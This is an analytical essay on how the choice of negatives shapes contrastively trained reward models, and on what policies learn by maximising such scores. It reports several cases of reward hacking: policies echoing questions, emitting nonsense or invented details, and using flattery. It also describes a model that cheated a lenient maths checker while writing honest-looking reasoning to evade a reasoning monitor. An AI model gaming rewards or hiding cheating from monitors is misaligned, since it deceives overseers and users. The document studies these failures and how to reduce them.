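The distribution of the negatives is the denominator of the density ratio in the ideal score. The table gives the ratio for five kinds of negative, leaving out offsets that depend only on the prompt. In it, x′ is what the prefix reveals about its page, such as topic and style, and π(y|x) is the probability that a language model writes y given x.

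| Negatives | Ideal score | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations from other documents | $\log \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$ | Topic, style and local fit |
| Text from the same document | $\log \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x')}$ | Order and local fit |
| Edited copies of the positive | A lead of $\log \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ for the correct version | The edited fact |
| A model's response to the same prompt | $\log \frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$ | Authorship |
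| The policy's wrong answers, against its right ones | Log-odds that y is correct | Correctness on that task |

### Text from other documents

With negatives from unrelated pages, the ideal score is PMI, and topic usually makes up most of it. Style also contributes, because a page tends to keep the same notation, layout and spelling.

Using other images' captions as negatives can teach a model little. In the image experiment, a model trained this way reached 99% training accuracy but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, while an untrained log-likelihood judge built from the same network scored 56.3%. A model trained mainly with edited copies of the right caption as negatives scored 58.2%.

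That last difference, of 2.3 points, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark's length-sensitive category is enough to account for all of it. The first model scored 22.4% in that category and the second 45.1%, and the other scores that Li and colleagues report imply that the category holds about a tenth of the pairs. The edited copies may have helped here only by weakening a preference about length.

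In *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried using text from other documents as negatives. They trained the language model itself, without a separate reward model. A continuation's score was its log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under a fixed earlier copy, and the loss favored a higher score for the true continuation than for the negatives. For Wikipedia, the model saw the first 15% of an article, and the negatives were the remainders of other articles.

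GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the resulting model's continuations over the real ones 45.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for ordinary training. Averaging the weights of the two models raised this to 53.8% at the best mixture tried. But MAUVE, which measures how closely the generated text as a whole resembles human text, rose from 0.524 to 0.610 even without averaging. The negatives seem to have made the model's text more like Wikipedia overall without improving individual continuations. Feng and colleagues suspect that the short prefixes made the negatives too noisy.

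### Text from the same page

If the negatives share the topic and style of the true continuation, those features cancel. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, prove the general result. They split the information in a context x into a part x′ and the rest. When the negatives come from p(y|x′), the ideal score is

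$$s^{*}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x',x)}{p(y\mid x')} + c(x,x'),$$

so anything about y that x′ already explains drops out. One of their examples is a conversation in which x′ is the latest remark. The negatives are replies that would suit that remark, and the network can pick out the true reply only by using what the speakers said earlier.

For a web page, PMI splits into the same two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)} = \log\frac{p(y\mid x')}{p(y)} + \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x')}.$$

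As an invented example, suppose that knowing the page's topic and style raises the log-probability of the true continuation by 80 bits, and knowing the exact prefix raises it by another 20. With negatives from the whole corpus, the ideal score is 100 bits for the true continuation, 80 for another passage from the page and 0 for an unrelated passage. With negatives only from the same page, the scores are 20, 0 and 0. Training then doesn't push the network to score an off-topic passage below an on-topic one that doesn't follow the prefix.

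The batches of Fan and colleagues mix the two kinds. If a share w of the negatives comes from the same page and the rest from the corpus, the ideal score is

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{w\,p(y\mid x') + (1-w)\,p(y)}.$$

Even a small w matters, because a passage from the same page is so much more probable under p(y|x′) than under p(y). With one neighbour among 31 negatives, the three scores become about 25, 5 and 0 bits. Topic now contributes at most log₂ 31, or 5 bits, instead of 80. (The calculation assumes independent draws, which neighbouring passages aren't.)

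The layout of the chunks also affects what the network can learn from neighbouring negatives. In a batch of consecutive chunks, the continuation of the previous chunk ends where the current prefix begins. The continuation of the next chunk starts 1,536 tokens after the prefix ends, and many web pages end before that point. The negative most likely to share the prefix's page is therefore the text just before it. To reject that text, the network has to detect that it belongs earlier, which requires judging order rather than quality.

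### Batch size and broken sentences

Using the three-billion-parameter Llama network, Fan and colleagues varied the negatives in two ways. They changed the number of chunks per batch and replaced the fixed cut, which can fall mid-sentence, with a cut at sentence boundaries. The table gives the highest gain on RewardBench 2 during training, in points.

| Setting | Mathematics | Safety | Other subsets | Overall |
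|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chunks per batch | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 16 chunks per batch | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 32 chunks per batch | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Cut only at sentence boundaries | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

Larger batches gave larger gains overall, although the difference between batches of 16 and 32 is within the benchmark's margin of error. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the number of comparisons, which rises from about 50,000 with batches of 8 to about 220,000 with batches of 32 for the same 11 million tokens. They found little benefit from larger batches for the Qwen networks, which started from higher scores.

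The gains rose with batch size even though larger batches dilute the most similar negatives. Each prefix has at most one immediately preceding chunk, which is one of 7 negatives in a batch of 8 but one of 31 in a batch of 32. The result therefore doesn't suggest that neighbouring chunks are the important negatives.

Fan and colleagues' explanation of the effect of sentence boundaries, however, depends on neighbouring passages. Their sentence-aware procedure packs whole sentences into blocks, discards blocks that are too short, and cuts each remaining block at the sentence boundary nearest the desired prefix length. They say discarding short blocks leaves batches of unrelated passages, which are easy to reject. When sentences can be split, more of the batch is contiguous text.

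A rival explanation is that a broken sentence makes the true continuation *easier* to recognise. If the prefix stops at "the area of the triangle is half the", a continuation that opens with "base times the height" fits, and one that opens in the middle of another sentence almost certainly doesn't. Many more openings would fit at a sentence boundary. On this account, the mid-sentence cut trains the network to notice whether the words on either side of the cut fit together, which a pre-trained language model can already judge from its next-token predictions. The gain would then support the view that the score tracks predictability.

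Training accuracy could distinguish the two accounts. It should be lower with mid-sentence cuts if the negatives are harder, and higher if the broken sentence reveals which continuation is correct. Fan and colleagues plot average score gaps for the mid-sentence version, but these can't settle the question without the same curve for the other version.

There are also reasons to doubt that discarding short blocks makes the negatives easier. Discarding them favours long pages, and a long page can supply several blocks to one batch. Besides changing the cut, the sentence-aware procedure adds end-of-sequence markers and lets the lengths vary.

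The 0.8 figure may also understate what the network learned with sentence boundaries. If the six subsets count equally, each subset's peak gain in that row averages out to 3.4 points, so the network improved on different subsets at different times rather than on all six at once.

Some evidence from images suggests that the difficulty of the negatives matters little by itself. Li and colleagues changed one, three or all of the editable words and phrases in each rejected caption. Changing more of them made the training task much easier, raising accuracy from 82% to 99.6%, but the score on each of two benchmarks stayed within 0.8 points. Their scoring layer sat on a frozen network, so the result may not hold when the whole network is trained.

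### Edited copies

Li and colleagues mostly use training pairs made up of a caption and an altered copy of it, with the original always as the positive. For example, one edit changes a red fence to a blue one in a caption about horses. The two captions have the same topic, author and length, and differ only in the colour of the fence.

They work out the effect in the same small model in which quality cancelled from PMI. A share η of the original captions is correct. Suppose an edit turns a correct caption into the incorrect version on the same topic, and an incorrect one into the correct version. Let Δ be the lead of the correct version in score. With probability η the correct version is the original, and with probability 1 − η it is the edited copy, so the expected loss is

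$$\eta\,\ell(\Delta) + (1-\eta)\,\ell(-\Delta).$$

Its derivative is σ(Δ) − η, which is zero at

$$\Delta^{*} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

If 80% of the originals are correct, the lead is log 4, or 1.39 nats. With independent negatives, the lead was zero for the same corpus, so the choice of negatives alone determines whether the bleach advice ties with the correct advice or loses to it. If only half of the originals are correct, the lead disappears, and if most are wrong, the ideal score is higher for the mistake.

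A real edit seldom repairs a mistake, since changing the colour of a wrongly described fence usually gives another wrong colour. If there are ten equally common wrong versions and an edit picks any other version at random, the correct version scores log 40, or 3.69 nats, higher than each wrong one. It scores higher as long as it is more common than any single mistake.

This follows from a more general rule. If an edit is as likely to turn a into b as b into a, the best score difference between a and b is log p(a|x) − log p(b|x), the difference in their predictability. Training on edited copies therefore favours the correct version only because writers are right more often than they are wrong in any particular way. Edited copies can also let a network reject the wrong version without checking it against the prompt. In one pair that Li and colleagues made for image generation, the edit turns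 a black motorcycle purple, and a network could reject the edited version just because purple motorcycles are rare.

For generated images, they made the negative by editing the prompt and rerunning the image generator with the same random seed. A model trained on these pairs agreed with 56.0% of the benchmark's preferences, 3.3 points more than the earlier model trained on images made for other prompts. But always choosing the more common label would score only 2.8 points lower, and the standard error with about 1,000 pairs is 1.6 points.

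Their best evidence for the whole view is an experiment that kept the type of edit fixed and changed only which edited pairs the model was trained on. They ranked the pairs by how much the edit lowered the score of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They then trained one scoring layer on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest, using the same two-billion-parameter network. The table gives each layer's accuracy in per cent.

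| Test | Edits CLIP missed | Edits CLIP noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The two reward models score nearly the same on one benchmark. On the second benchmark, one model leads by 6.4 points on hallucination, and the other leads by about as much on reasoning. The hallucination gap is nearly three standard errors, but the reasoning gap comes from only 317 pairs and could be due to chance. A repeat with a four-billion-parameter network and fewer pairs gave a 4.4-point gap on hallucination.

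It is less clear which property of the edits caused the gap. CLIP truncates text at 77 tokens and the captions average 150 words, so in 43% of pairs the edit is in the part that gets cut off. The "missed" group comes from these pairs, so the two groups may differ in the position of the edit as much as in how visible the changed fact is.

### What the negatives leave undecided

The view in its strict form is too strong even for the experiments of Li and colleagues, who acknowledge that the network's internal representation also matters. With the same negatives, training the scoring layer on an intermediate layer of the four-billion-parameter network instead of the last one improved the result by 5.8 points.

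Length is a clearer case. Some edits drop or replace sentences, so the average negative is about 5% shorter than its positive. If the choice of negatives alone decided what is measured, longer responses should score slightly higher. But of the two image models with opposite length correlations, only the larger one tends to give longer responses higher scores.

The way the loss combines captions helps explain how this can happen. Only one comparison in eight is between a caption and its own edited copy. The other seven compare it with edited copies of other captions, whose lengths differ for many reasons. Nothing in the loss makes those differences cancel, and their effect on the score depends on how each network represents length alongside other features.

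The positives mattered less, at least when CLIP selected them. Li and colleagues trained on the quarter of captions that best matched their images according to CLIP, on the quarter that matched worst, and on a random quarter. The results on Multimodal RewardBench were 68.5%, 67.8% and 69.8% respectively, so choosing better-matched captions had no visible benefit. On text, however, Fan and colleagues got a somewhat larger gain from the better of their two web collections, using the same kind of negatives for both.

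### Text by another author

Developers often get a negative by having a language model write a worse response. If the positive comes from a person, the two responses then differ in authorship as well as quality. The ideal score is log p(y|x) − log π(y|x), which is high for anything people write more often than the model does.

Li and colleagues tested this with human captions as positives and a model's captions of the same images as negatives. The resulting reward model preferred captions that sound human. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When it chose among 16 captions from a policy, 42.2% of its choices mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, compared with 39.0% for random choices.

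The model-written text wasn't itself the problem. In another run, the positive was the model's own caption and the negative was an edited copy of it. That reward model scored 68.9%, about the same as one trained on edited human captions.

Feng and colleagues got good results with the kind of negatives that failed for images. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on instructions with human-written replies, using the model's own replies as negatives. GPT-3.5 preferred the trained model's reply to the human one 56.0% of the time, up from 50.5% with ordinary training. Ranking the negatives by their similarity to the human reply raised this to 64.3%.

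The results are compatible because the two teams use the score differently. Feng and colleagues want the model to write more like the people who wrote the replies, and the ratio of human to model probability measures the remaining difference. Li and colleagues use the score to choose between two model-written responses, and the one that sounds more human isn't necessarily more accurate.

In POLAR, Dou and colleagues make authorship the whole task. The reward model reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate. In the positive case, the same language model wrote the reference and the candidate, and in the negative case a different one wrote the candidate. Because both candidates answer the same prompt, the prompt plays the part of x′ in the result of Sordoni and colleagues, and what it explains cancels. With many models to draw from, the ideal score is roughly

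$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x,\tau)}{p(y\mid x)},$$

where τ is the reference. It measures how much the reference raises the probability of the candidate beyond what the prompt explains, so a candidate scores well if it looks like the work of the same author.

Scoring candidates against a reference doesn't inherently favor good responses, since a bad reference would make bad candidates score highest. To favor good responses, Dou and colleagues use references from people or strong models, then train the reward model further on human rankings. For each prompt in this second stage, annotators rank three responses from one model. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second above the third.

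Dou and colleagues report that after both stages, their reward model predicted preferences on science and engineering questions with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. Their ablation better shows what the authorship stage contributes. An eight-billion-parameter policy averaged 56.5% on 20 benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 63.2% after training with the seven-billion-parameter POLAR model, and 60.8% after training with a reward model that had learned only from the human rankings. The authorship stage therefore added 2.4 points as preparation for training on human rankings.

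### A policy's own errors

The remaining option is to compare a policy's correct responses with its incorrect ones. Author and prompt are then the same on both sides. If the positives are the responses to x that a checker accepts and the negatives are those it rejects, Bayes' rule turns the density ratio into

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x,y)} + c(x).$$

A perfect network's score would go to plus or minus infinity, since the checker either accepts a response or doesn't. A real network's score is roughly the log-odds that the response is correct, given the information the network can extract from it. Length and style still affect the score if they correlate with correctness, but now as evidence of it.

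Li and colleagues collected 3,462 such pairs from two policies. About 70% came from questions with known answers. The rest were captions, which a program labelled by comparing the objects they mention with those in the image. They then used each reward model to choose among 16 captions. The table shows the percentage of chosen captions that mention an object not in the image, averaged over four tests, so lower is better.

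| Selection method | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 39.0 |
| Most probable token at every step, no selection | 37.1 |
| Trained on human against model captions | 42.2 |
| Trained on edited copies (8B) | 39.6 |
| Trained on the policies' verified errors (2B) | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice | 7.6 |

Of the trained reward models in the table, only the one trained on verified errors beat the policy's default caption, by 5.1 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). When Li and colleagues left out every training pair from one of the two sets of caption prompts and tested on that set, the improvement was still 4.1 points. Training on edited copies gave no improvement, perhaps because a policy's real mistakes don't look like edits. When the negatives are edited copies, the ideal score depends on how much a caption resembles an edited one, and 16 captions from the same policy may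 all look unedited.

The same program labelled the training captions and measured the 5.1-point result, so the reward model could have learned to favour captions that avoid naming objects the program checks for. Such captions may be less informative without being more accurate in other ways.

The same reward model did worse at judging other models' responses, scoring 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for a model of the same size trained on edited copies. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the benchmark's errors being closer to edits than to this policy's mistakes. They avoided this loss with a four-billion-parameter network by taking the scoring layer already trained on edited copies and training it further on 2,400 verified pairs. Its benchmark score rose slightly, from 68.0% to 69.0%.

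Image generation gave a similar result. On 160 difficult prompts, a reward model trained on verified successes and failures chose an image that passed the automatic check 5.4 points more often than random choice did. Reward models trained on edited prompts gained 2.5 points, and CLIP, with no extra training, gained 3.0. The interval for the 5.4-point gain is 0.5 to 10.3, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

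Of the five kinds of negative, verified errors most directly make correctness the difference between positives and negatives, but they depend on an answer key or a checking program to identify which responses are correct. Fan and colleagues' web continuations are not checked this way, so any preference for correct answers in a model trained on them must come from regularities in the text or from what the network learned before reward training.

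## What a policy learns by maximising the score

When a reward model only ranks existing responses, its mistakes affect which ones people see. Training a policy on the score also makes the policy write responses it rarely wrote before. If the score were exactly PMI, we could calculate which responses those would be.

### The best policy under a penalty

Developers usually keep a copy of the policy from before the training, called the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives the response y, π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model, r(x, y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. For one prompt, training tries to maximise

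$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

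where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by e^{r/β} and then normalised. A reward offset that depends only on the prompt multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, which cancels in the normalisation.

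Now take PMI as the reward, and suppose that the reference model imitates the corpus perfectly, so that π_ref(y|x) is p(y|x). In bits,

$$\log_2 \pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \log_2 p(y\mid x) + \frac{\text{PMI}(x,y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}.$$

The most probable reply under this policy maximises log p(y|x) − λ log p(y), where λ = 1/(1 + β). Dialogue researchers used the same objective to avoid bland replies. With a strong penalty (large β), λ is close to 0 and the objective is close to predictability, log p(y|x), while with a weak penalty (small β), λ is close to 1 and the objective is close to PMI.

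In the example of red wine on a wool jumper, the courtesy (A) is four times as likely as the repeated question (D) in the corpus. But the repeated question has 37 bits more PMI, so it becomes the more likely of the two under the policy once β falls below 37/2 = 18.5. At β = 10 it is about three times as likely as the courtesy, and at β = 1 about 34 billion times. The repeated question has the highest PMI of the six, so none of the others becomes more likely than it as β shrinks further.

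Suppose the policy can choose only among these replies, excluding the repeated question. The next table gives each remaining reply's share of the policy's output, except for the random string (E), whose share is always close to zero.

| Reply | Reference model | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: generic courtesy | nearly 100% | 81.8% | 6.8% | 0.0001% |
| B: correct, plain advice | 0.0001% | 14.5% | 69.0% | 3.0% |
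| C: wrong advice | 0.00002% | 3.6% | 17.3% | 0.8% |
| F: correct, detailed advice | about 0 | 0.08% | 6.8% | 96.2% |

The plain advice overtakes the courtesy when β falls below 0.7, and the detailed advice overtakes the plain advice below 0.5. Both changes are improvements. But the wrong advice has the same PMI as the plain advice, so it remains a quarter as likely as the plain advice at every β. The reward therefore makes advice more common without making it more reliable. At β = 0.6, the policy tells about one user in six to bleach the jumper, which the reference model almost never did.

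The centering penalty lowers these thresholds because it compresses high scores. With the penalised ideal scores calculated earlier, the repeated question overtakes the courtesy at β = 0.96 instead of 18.5, and the plain advice does so at 0.096 instead of 0.7. The detailed advice overtakes the plain advice only below about 0.00002. A policy trained on that score would learn to write replies that belong to the prompt, but the score would barely reward it for making them more specific.

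### Repeating the question

Echoing the question scores well only because the corpus contains repeated questions. Forum users quote the message they are answering, and worked solutions often restate the exercise. Without such repeats, a copy would be no more likely after the question than anywhere else, and its PMI would be zero or negative.

A policy can also echo the question and then answer it. For a reply made of a first part u and a second part v, PMI follows a chain rule:

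$$\text{PMI}(x, uv) = \text{PMI}(x,u) + \log\frac{p(v\mid x,u)}{p(v\mid u)}.$$

If u is the question repeated in full, both probabilities in the fraction are for text that follows the question, so they are nearly equal and the last term is close to zero whatever v contains. A policy that opens every reply by restating the question would get the 38 bits for doing so and almost no further reward for the answer, whether the answer was plain, detailed or wrong. This habit would look harmless to users, who might even like it, but it would make the score nearly useless for judging the rest of the reply.

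The threshold of 18.5 applies if the reference model echoes as often as web text does. An assistant trained to follow instructions probably echoes less often. If it repeats the question with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ instead of 2⁻¹², the threshold against the courtesy falls to about 1.2. The echo would also be hard to find, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. But restating part of the question is much more common, so a policy could reach full repetition in small steps.

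A network trained by Fan and colleagues' recipe may not score an echo as highly as exact PMI does. Its most similar negatives often come from just before the prefix, and learning to reject text that belongs earlier could carry over to copies of the prefix. But the prefix itself is never a negative. Adding it would be a simple precaution. If one negative in 32 were a copy of the prompt, the ideal score of the repeated question would fall from 38 bits to −7, below the random string. (In practice the copies would have to match the other continuations in length, or the network could reject them on length alone.)

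The closest observed case is *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which trained a chat model on 147 million exchanges from Reddit and then used reinforcement learning to try to make its replies less bland. The reward was the probability of the user's message given the reply, estimated by a second model trained on reversed conversations. For a fixed message, this reward ranks replies in the same order as PMI. The reward on held-out data rose steadily, but the policy easily collapsed into repeating the user's message.

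Zhang and colleagues describe the collapse as a local optimum and suspect that transformers, the type of network they used, are powerful enough to get stuck in one. The calculation above suggests a simpler explanation, that a copy of the message is close to the best possible reply under this reward. Zhang and colleagues left regularised training for later work, so their run probably had no penalty like the one above. The run shows that a policy can learn to copy the message in practice, but its reward came from a language model's probabilities, and a contrastively trained network might score copies differently.

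Zhang and colleagues used the same reward only to choose among 16 sampled replies, and it did no such damage. Compared with the model's most probable replies, the share of distinct word pairs rose from 26.3% to 45.6%, while BLEU, which measures overlap with human replies, fell from 4.56% to 3.94%. Some of the added variety must come from the sampling. Best-of-N selection is safer here because it can't make any response more than N times as likely as before. If the policy echoes once in 4,096 replies, choosing the best of 16 raises that to at most once in 256, however high the echo scores.

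One recent policy did not learn to copy under a mutual-information reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, wanted a model's written reasoning to reveal what its final output would do. They sampled 16 reasoning texts for each problem and rewarded a text for making the output more probable than it was on average across the 16:

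$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i\mid z_i,x_i) - \log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x_i).$$

Here zᵢ is the reasoning and oᵢ the output. This mutual-information reward was added to the task reward. In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model could cheat on mathematics problems because the checker accepted any negative number. Training against a second model that inspected the reasoning taught the Qwen model to write honest-looking reasoning while still cheating. The mutual-information reward reduced this behaviour.

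Anwar and colleagues had worried that the reasoning would copy the output, but they didn't see this happen. They attribute this partly to the model writing the reasoning first, when the output is not yet fixed and there is nothing definite to copy. A policy answering a prompt lacks that protection because the text it could copy is already there. Copying could also earn less under their reward, because the average in the second term includes the text's own probability, which limits the estimate to log 16, or 4 bits. They also divided the estimate by the output's length and capped the result.

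### Relevant, irrelevant and invented detail

The detailed advice wins at low β because its details are tied to the prompt. A detail that is merely rare doesn't raise the score. For example, if the writer gives their house number as 4,716, that number is as improbable after this question as after any other, so its PMI is zero and the penalty discourages it.

The training loss also partly protects against rewarding rarity, because it discourages any bonus that ignores the prefix. But it does so only for text like the training data, and a policy can write other kinds of text.

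CLIP measures how well a text matches an image. It learned from web images and their captions by contrasting matching pairs with mismatched ones, so its similarity score is a rough learned counterpart of PMI. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained a captioning model for 15 epochs on human captions, then for another 25 with CLIP's score as the reward. The second stage had no term to keep the model close to where it started.

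The new captions were more specific than human captions. Given a new caption, a CLIP model ranked the right image first 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for human captions and 21.8% for the captioner before it was trained with the CLIP reward. This test favours the policy because CLIP also supplied the reward. Better evidence is that the new captions contained more of the words people used to describe the background, with recall rising from 11.6% to 20.8%.

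The captions were also badly written. One caption of an airport ended in "a terminal window motion position area motionn". Under exact PMI, such an ending would add nothing to the score, since nonsense is no more likely for this image than for another. CLIP had not been trained as a language model and apparently scored the broken text slightly higher, so the policy learned to produce it because nothing else in training discouraged it. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) reports the same problem, with repeated words and captions that lacked grammatical or logical structure.

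*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* largely fixed the writing with a second reward. It trained a small network to tell human captions from copies with words repeated, removed or shuffled, and added the network's score to CLIP's. CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, recovered from 11.2 to 71.0, although it had been 110.3 before the CLIP reward. The captions still led to the right image more often than human ones did (35.8%), and the recall of background words stayed at 21.8%. Annotators preferred the new captions in 49.0% of comparisons and the original captioner's in 41.8%. So the association score taught the policy to include useful detail, but teaching the other qualities of a good caption took a second reward.

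False details are harder to catch, because they can be as closely associated with the prompt as true ones. Hou and Chen (2026), in *ConTra*, met this problem in document search. Search systems cut long documents into chunks, and a chunk may no longer include the company or year it is about. ConTra trains small language models to write a short introduction for each chunk. The reward depends on how much the introduction raises the chunk's relevance to a training query, as scored by two frozen search models. The policy reads the document but not the query, so it can't copy the query.

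The policy can still invent names and dates that match what people are likely to ask. Hou and Chen point out that putting an executive's name on a passage about someone else raises both relevance scores if the query is about that executive. They therefore added a penalty based on a third model's judgement of whether the source supports the introduction. The maximum penalty is ten times the maximum bonus from the reranker, the second search model. When they removed the penalty, the share of introductions with factual errors rose from 4.5% to 16.0% in a manual check of 200 chunks.

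Removing the fact check barely changed the search results. For the largest of the three policies, the quality of the first search stage rose slightly, from 0.745 to 0.756 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only the final ranking got worse, from 0.847 to 0.839. This is the same problem as in the example of the plain advice and the bleach, but in a trained policy. The reward models in *ConTra* are not continuation-trained, but nothing in the PMI formula would make a continuation-trained one better at detecting an invented detail.

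### Longer replies

Applied word by word, the chain rule shows why PMI tends to favour long replies. Each new token yₜ adds

$$\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where y_{<t} is the reply so far. Some tokens add a negative amount. But if the token comes from p(yₜ|x, y_{<t}), as it does for real continuations, the average is a KL divergence and can't be negative. On average, going on never lowers the score.

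The penalty does little to prevent this. Suppose the reference model has a 90% chance of stopping at some point, and otherwise adds an explanation that raises the reply's PMI by 6 bits. The best policy adds the explanation more than half the time when β is below 6/log₂ 9, or about 1.9. The gains are limited because a reply's PMI can't exceed −log p(x). Once a reply has made the prompt easy to guess, further sentences can raise its PMI only slightly.

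A reward model trained on continuations may not follow this pattern, because the loss doesn't determine how its score changes with length. A policy trained to maximise that score might write longer replies, shorter ones, or replies of about the same length.

*ConTra* has the clearest example of a policy's text getting longer. Hou and Chen normally subtract a penalty for each token beyond the sixteenth. Without this penalty, the average introduction written by their largest policy grew from 17.7 to 239.2 tokens, and the final search quality fell from 0.847 to 0.708. For a document about a wildlife sanctuary in Thailand, the policy repeated the sanctuary's location and protected status in front of passage after passage. This made each passage look more relevant but also made the passages hard to tell apart.

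The reward couldn't reflect this because it scored one passage at a time with frozen models. A reward model trained on web continuations has the same limitation. Its estimate of how common a remark is comes from the corpus, so a remark that was rare there keeps its full score even after the policy starts adding it to thousands of replies.

An experiment by Li and colleagues had the opposite result. They trained a two-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from pairs of better and worse responses. Each pair consisted of the reward model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses out of 16 from the policy itself. Captions became 7% shorter, falling from 245 to 228 words, even though the scores of this eight-billion-parameter reward model had risen with length on the benchmark. Training on randomly ordered pairs left the length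 at 245 words.

A reward model's preference about length in one kind of text may not predict what a policy learns from it in another. The evidence is weak, because the training changed the policy very little and the reward model had learned mostly from edited captions instead of mismatched ones. The choice of reward also made little difference to accuracy. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 8.3% to 7.9% with the reward model's pairs and to 8.2% with random pairs.

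### Bland replies under a likelihood reward

A policy trained on predictability would fail in the opposite direction. With log p(y|x) as the reward and the same reference model, the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto p(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

This sharpens the policy's starting distribution, just as lowering the sampling temperature to β/(1 + β) would if temperature could be applied to whole replies. Likely replies become more likely. The courtesy is four times as likely as the repeated question in the corpus, 16 times as likely at β = 1 and about four million times as likely at β = 0.1. The ranking of replies never changes, so no value of β makes the advice the most likely reply. Each extra token lowers the reward, so the policy also learns to write short replies.

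This would be the result if continuation training produced the "mode-seeking" that Fan and colleagues hope for, and the mode were the most probable reply. Dialogue researchers turned to mutual information to avoid it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) was an early attempt to train a policy on mutual information. Part of that score can only be computed from a finished reply, so it could not be used to choose words one at a time. The paper instead had the policy write a whole reply, scored it with one model running forwards and one running backwards, and used the result as the reward.

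The replies can be wrong in both failures, but the two are easy to tell apart. A policy trained on predictability gives many different prompts the same few replies, while one trained on PMI gives each prompt a reply that would suit no other.

### What continuation-trained rewards have done so far

The best evidence about optimisation against a continuation-trained score comes from best-of-N selection, where a larger N means stronger optimisation. In the test on grade-school mathematics described earlier, Fan and colleagues found that their reward model remained reliable at large N only with the centering penalty.

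The problem was hard to predict from RewardBench 2 scores. The table shows each version's highest gains during training, in points, and the gain in the best accuracy reached at any N.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Safety | Other subsets | Overall | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without centering | 16.9 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| With centering | 16.4 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 5.2.) The version that failed at large N had slightly higher peaks in every group of subsets. Its overall peak was lower, presumably because the subsets peaked at different times. Someone who looked only at the mathematics column would have picked the wrong model for a mathematics task.

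Drawing more samples can expose rare scoring errors. If one response in a hundred gets a very high score it doesn't deserve, a set of four samples has a 4% chance of including such a response, and a set of 32 has a 28% chance. Fan and colleagues don't describe the responses that won at large N. Echoes are an unlikely cause, because selection is limited to what the policy already writes. Derailed solutions are a better guess, since the team sampled at temperature 1 without excluding improbable tokens.

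This failure would be worse in reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to produce the responses that get absurdly high scores. Human labels don't remove the risk. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a 2025 paper, describes policies that earn high scores from ordinary preference-trained reward models through wordiness, an agreeable tone or flattery.

The policies Fan and colleagues trained showed no collapse in accuracy, but the runs put limited pressure on the score. Each run made five passes through its training problems in batches of 512, or about 73 updates for GSM8K. The 512-token limit kept the replies from growing very long, and reporting only the best pass would hide any decline in later passes.

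They used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, but it was weaker than it may sound. Because GRPO rescales the scores within each group, this weight corresponds to a β of roughly 0.1 times the standard deviation of the group's scores. If that standard deviation is about 1, β is about 0.1. In the jumper example, that is low enough for the repeated question to overtake the courtesy under either version of the ideal score, as long as the policy initially echoes as often as web text does. The short training and the rarity of echoes in the starting policy probably protected against echoing more than the penalty did.

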